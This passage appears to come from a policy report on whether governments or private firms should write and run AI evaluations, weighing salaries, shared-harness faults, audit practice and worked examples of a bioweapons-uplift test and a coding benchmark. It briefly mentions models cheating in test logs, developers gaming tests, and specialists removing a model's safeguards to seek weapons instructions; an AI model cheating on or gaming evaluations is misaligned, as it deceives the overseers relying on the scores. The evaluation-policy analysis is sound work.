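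Staff can also learn by running other people's tests and trying to break them. Hamin and Edelman, at CAISI, the American centre, learned a lot about cheating from logs of tests that outsiders had written. Still, somebody who has never had to decide what counts as success on a task will probably miss some of the ways that decision can go wrong. This is a good reason for a public body to write a few of the tests it uses, but not all of them. The benefit also lasts only as long as the staff stay, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had lost people.

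### Arguments against it

Opponents can argue that a public test suite will have too few good engineers, because designing AI tests takes the same skills as building AI models and governments can't match what developers pay for those skills. Egan and colleagues give figures that support this argument, although they want a much larger public testing centre, with $59.2 million a year. The best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's budget request for 2025 had a salary of $164,000, while in November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

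Britain has partly avoided this problem. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI hired specialists through approved exceptions to the normal recruitment rules, an approach the commission has since extended to other organisations. Most of AISI's offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised the job of AISI's director at £100,000, which is less than some of the director's engineers could earn. AISI has still recruited well, perhaps because few employers can offer work on other companies' unreleased models. Ordinary civil service rules therefore don't suit this work, but that isn't a reason to leave it to contractors, who also have to pay market salaries and will charge the government for them.

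A second objection is that an official test can stall progress in a field. Developers concentrate on the test they must pass to sell their products, researchers with other ideas struggle to get attention, and the official test changes slowly. The field then spends years improving its scores on an old measure. Thurnherr and colleagues warn more mildly that overconfident official expectations could leave outside testers less room to experiment.

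But this damage comes much more from the consequences of passing or failing than from who owns the test. Chatbot Arena was private and had no legal force, yet Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. A law that named a private test would make it as hard to change as a public one. Legislators can reduce the risk by naming the ability they care about and letting technical staff choose and replace the test.

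The objection about shared bugs applies to the harness. If everyone uses the same public software, a fault in it affects everyone's results, and nobody notices because all the results agree. The security researcher Dan Geer and several colleagues made the general version of this argument in 2003, about the world's dependence on Microsoft. Inspect's users had a similar problem when one update to an outside library broke many tests at once, although those tests failed visibly.

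Suppose a harness has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault that spoils a particular result. If two laboratories use it, there is a 5 per cent chance that both get that result wrong. With two separate harnesses, each equally reliable, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent if the faults are independent. They probably aren't fully independent. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Each separate harness would also have fewer users, so its bugs would take longer to find. A sensible compromise is to share one harness for most work and repeat the most important results on another.

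Public money might also drive out independent testers, because free government tests make it harder for anyone else to charge for theirs, and the government hires from the same small pool of people. Thurnherr and colleagues come closest to this argument. They list as a disadvantage of writing tests inside government that it does nothing to encourage outside developers. They also worry that a public institute could become a single point of failure if it lost its budget.

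There is little evidence on whether public ownership of the tests helps or harms independent testers. Inspect seems to have helped them, since Apollo Research and METR chose to build on it. Hiring is a more serious concern. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing, about as many as Brundage and colleagues found in the whole independent field. Hiring that many people quickly would take a large part of the field's workforce. A government could do less harm by training new people and paying outside organisations for some of the work.

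The final objection is that a public testing body may create confidence that the evidence doesn't justify, because people trust a government's findings more than a company's and tests of dangerous capabilities are still unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety work, worried that current evaluation methods were not mature enough for what governments and society need from them. It wanted tests that could show a serious risk was present and tests that could rule one out. Developers may value official authority for their own reasons. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

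Governments have to make decisions about AI before the science is mature. Without their own results, they would probably rely on the developers' results, which have the same weaknesses and also a conflict of interest. A public body can limit false confidence by showing how it reached a result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. This is a good reply to the objection if the government follows the advice, but it fails if officials can stop publication, so political control matters a great deal here.

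### What nine other industries suggest

Stein and colleagues looked at who audits what in nine fields:

- aviation
- medical software
- radio devices
- company accounts
- financial securities
- large online platforms
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
- cybersecurity in power grids
- cybersecurity at defence contractors

All the cases are American except online platforms, for which the paper uses the European Union. For each audit, the paper examines how far public bodies were involved in designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

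Public bodies generally did more in industries with high "criticality". This combines four things: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies also did more in industries with only a few large companies. From this, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step method for AI:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or somebody a public body appoints.
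2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. This matters more when there are many audits and the risks are lower.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

They conclude that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could check companies' management and security under public supervision, and could run standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access to the model.

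The method is sensible, but the nine cases support it only weakly, because an industry's usual practice is poor evidence of what works there. The study describes what regulators do and acknowledges that it doesn't measure whether their arrangements work. Some of those arrangements failed badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies that issuers chose and paid gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Aviation has heavy public involvement, but the US regulator had delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

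The conclusion rests more on the argument that auditors are lenient with clients who choose them. The evidence for this argument, the Gujarat experiment, is much better. But the auditors in Gujarat stayed private, so the result supports private testers appointed by the government at least as much as it supports government staff.

The staffing estimates are even less certain. Stein and colleagues scaled each regulator's audit staff to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion.

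| Field | Actual audit staff | Staff after scaling to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |

The scaled figures range from under 30 to 2,000, and the highest is scaled from a team of 40. Revenue is also a doubtful guide, because the work depends on how many models need testing and how thoroughly. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough approximations, and a finance ministry should treat them that way.

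### Who should write the tests?

The study of nine industries is mostly about who runs and judges a test. Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should write it, which is closer to the question of ownership. They compare four options: a public institute writes the test alone, writes it with contractors, pays outsiders to write it independently, or leaves it to AI companies.

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing, though its summary mentions nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it calls for, the secrecy of the information, how urgently a test is needed, and whether the test's developer has a strong incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily others can check that the test works.

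A government would first use these criteria to identify who can write the test, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence. A company with a conflict of interest could still be acceptable if a public body could tell if its test was faulty.

For the long term, the memo favours a market of independent test writers under public supervision, with public grants and free tools to get it started. It supports this with an argument about incentives but no new data. Its contributors included people from AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biological tests, and outside organisations like the last two could benefit from the grants. The criteria are still useful because a reader can apply them without accepting the memo's case for a market.

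### Arrangements between public and private

A government can pay for tests without writing or owning them all. Four arrangements are already in use or within easy reach.

| Arrangement | Who controls the test | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a non-profit maintainer | Non-profit, usually with open code | Harnesses and published tests | Repairs stop when the grant does |
| Contract with a firm | Depends on the contract | Specialist questions | The government needs the firm for replacements |
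| International consortium | Members jointly | Methods, languages, shared software | Slow decisions and more chances of a leak |
| Purchase of private tests | The seller | Quick access to existing tests | The seller may have developers as customers |

Grants suit open software because another organisation can take over the code if the maintainer fails. The funding gap at Inspect Evals shows that grants need to last several years and include money for repairs.

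Contracts give the government more say over what a test covers, as happened with DualChem. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division of work is reasonable if the government can also inspect the questions. The firm's owners may also have an interest in the results. Meta, which bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025, develops models that a test like DualChem could measure. A contract should therefore specify who may see the questions and who owns them when it ends, and should oblige the firm to supply a new set at an agreed price.

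The international network of testing institutes could grow into a consortium. AISI describes its members as mostly working towards agreed methods for now. Sharing a harness would be an easy next step, but sharing secret questions would be harder. If each of ten members had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. To get round this, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers run the most critical tests on behalf of the others, though the other countries would have to trust results they couldn't fully check.

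The US government already has access to private tests through research and data agreements. According to a NIST presentation (2026), its partners include METR, Scale, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and the agreements let the centre share benchmarks it has improved. Using private tests is cheaper than writing everything from scratch. But a government that only buys tests would struggle to judge their quality, so it would still need some staff with experience of writing them.

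### A test of help with biological weapons

A government that wants to know whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon needs at least two tests, and the criteria lead to different answers for them.

In the first test, specialists get full access to the model, remove its safeguards and try to obtain detailed weapons instructions. They need classified knowledge to judge whether the instructions would work. Under the three-step method, this test is highly critical on all four counts, so a public body or its appointees should run it. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies write it as well. Public bodies have the knowledge and the clearances, and a developer would have an obvious interest in an easier test.

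This is also where public ownership costs most. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a centre with a computing facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist foreign governments. The facility would need only a few hundred advanced chips, far fewer than developers use for training. But the whole centre, which would also do research and advise the president in emergencies, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. A government that can't afford such security shouldn't ask developers for copies of their models. It could send its specialists to work on the developers' premises instead.

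The second test measures whether the model makes a beginner more capable using only public information. Researchers could give half of a group of beginners the model and the other half ordinary internet access, set both halves harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and compare the results. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend paying several outside organisations to develop tests like this, and possibly requiring AI companies to develop some too. A government gains from having several groups try different designs because the test involves no secrets, the risk can arise in many ways, and few people have the right expertise.

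They also expect such a study to be fairly cheap, which looks optimistic. If 20 per cent of beginners succeed without the model and 40 per cent succeed with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. All 160 or so would need laboratory space and supervision.

An outside group could therefore design and run the second test, but the government should still judge the result. A mistake would do as much harm as one in the first test, and officials may know from secret sources which of the beginners' difficulties would stop an attacker.

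### An ordinary coding benchmark

Suppose the government wants to know how well a model fixes faults in ordinary business software. A test writer collects several hundred real faults, the model tries to repair each one, and a program checks whether the repaired software works. Neither study covers a coding test in detail, but their criteria are easy to apply to this one.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Ordinary coding |
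|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders if the result is wrong | Possibly catastrophic | Usually small |
| Secrecy of the information | Some of it classified | None, apart from hidden tasks |
| Access to the model | Full access for the first test | Ordinary paid access |
| Expertise | Rare | Common in industry |
| Cost of checking a claim | High | Low, because software does the scoring |
| Number of tests in demand | Few | Many |

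Almost every criterion favours private ownership of a test that compares coding assistants. Many organisations can write such a test, and they have a commercial reason to, because customers want to compare products. Even an AI company could write one, as long as outsiders could inspect the tasks and rerun them. If the test were bad, a buyer might choose a slightly worse coding assistant, but could usually switch.

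A government may still want to run coding tests. According to NIST's presentation, its centre already uses automated software engineering tests to measure general capability. A government can run a private test on a public harness and spend its test-writing budget on subjects that nobody else can cover.

The answer changes if the government uses the score for a more serious purpose, such as restricting any model that scores above a certain level. It might do this because the skills needed to repair business software also help a model find weaknesses in it. A wrong score could then let a dangerous model through, and developers would have a strong reason to game the test. In that case, the government should hold its own secret set of tasks, even if a private organization still owns the public version.
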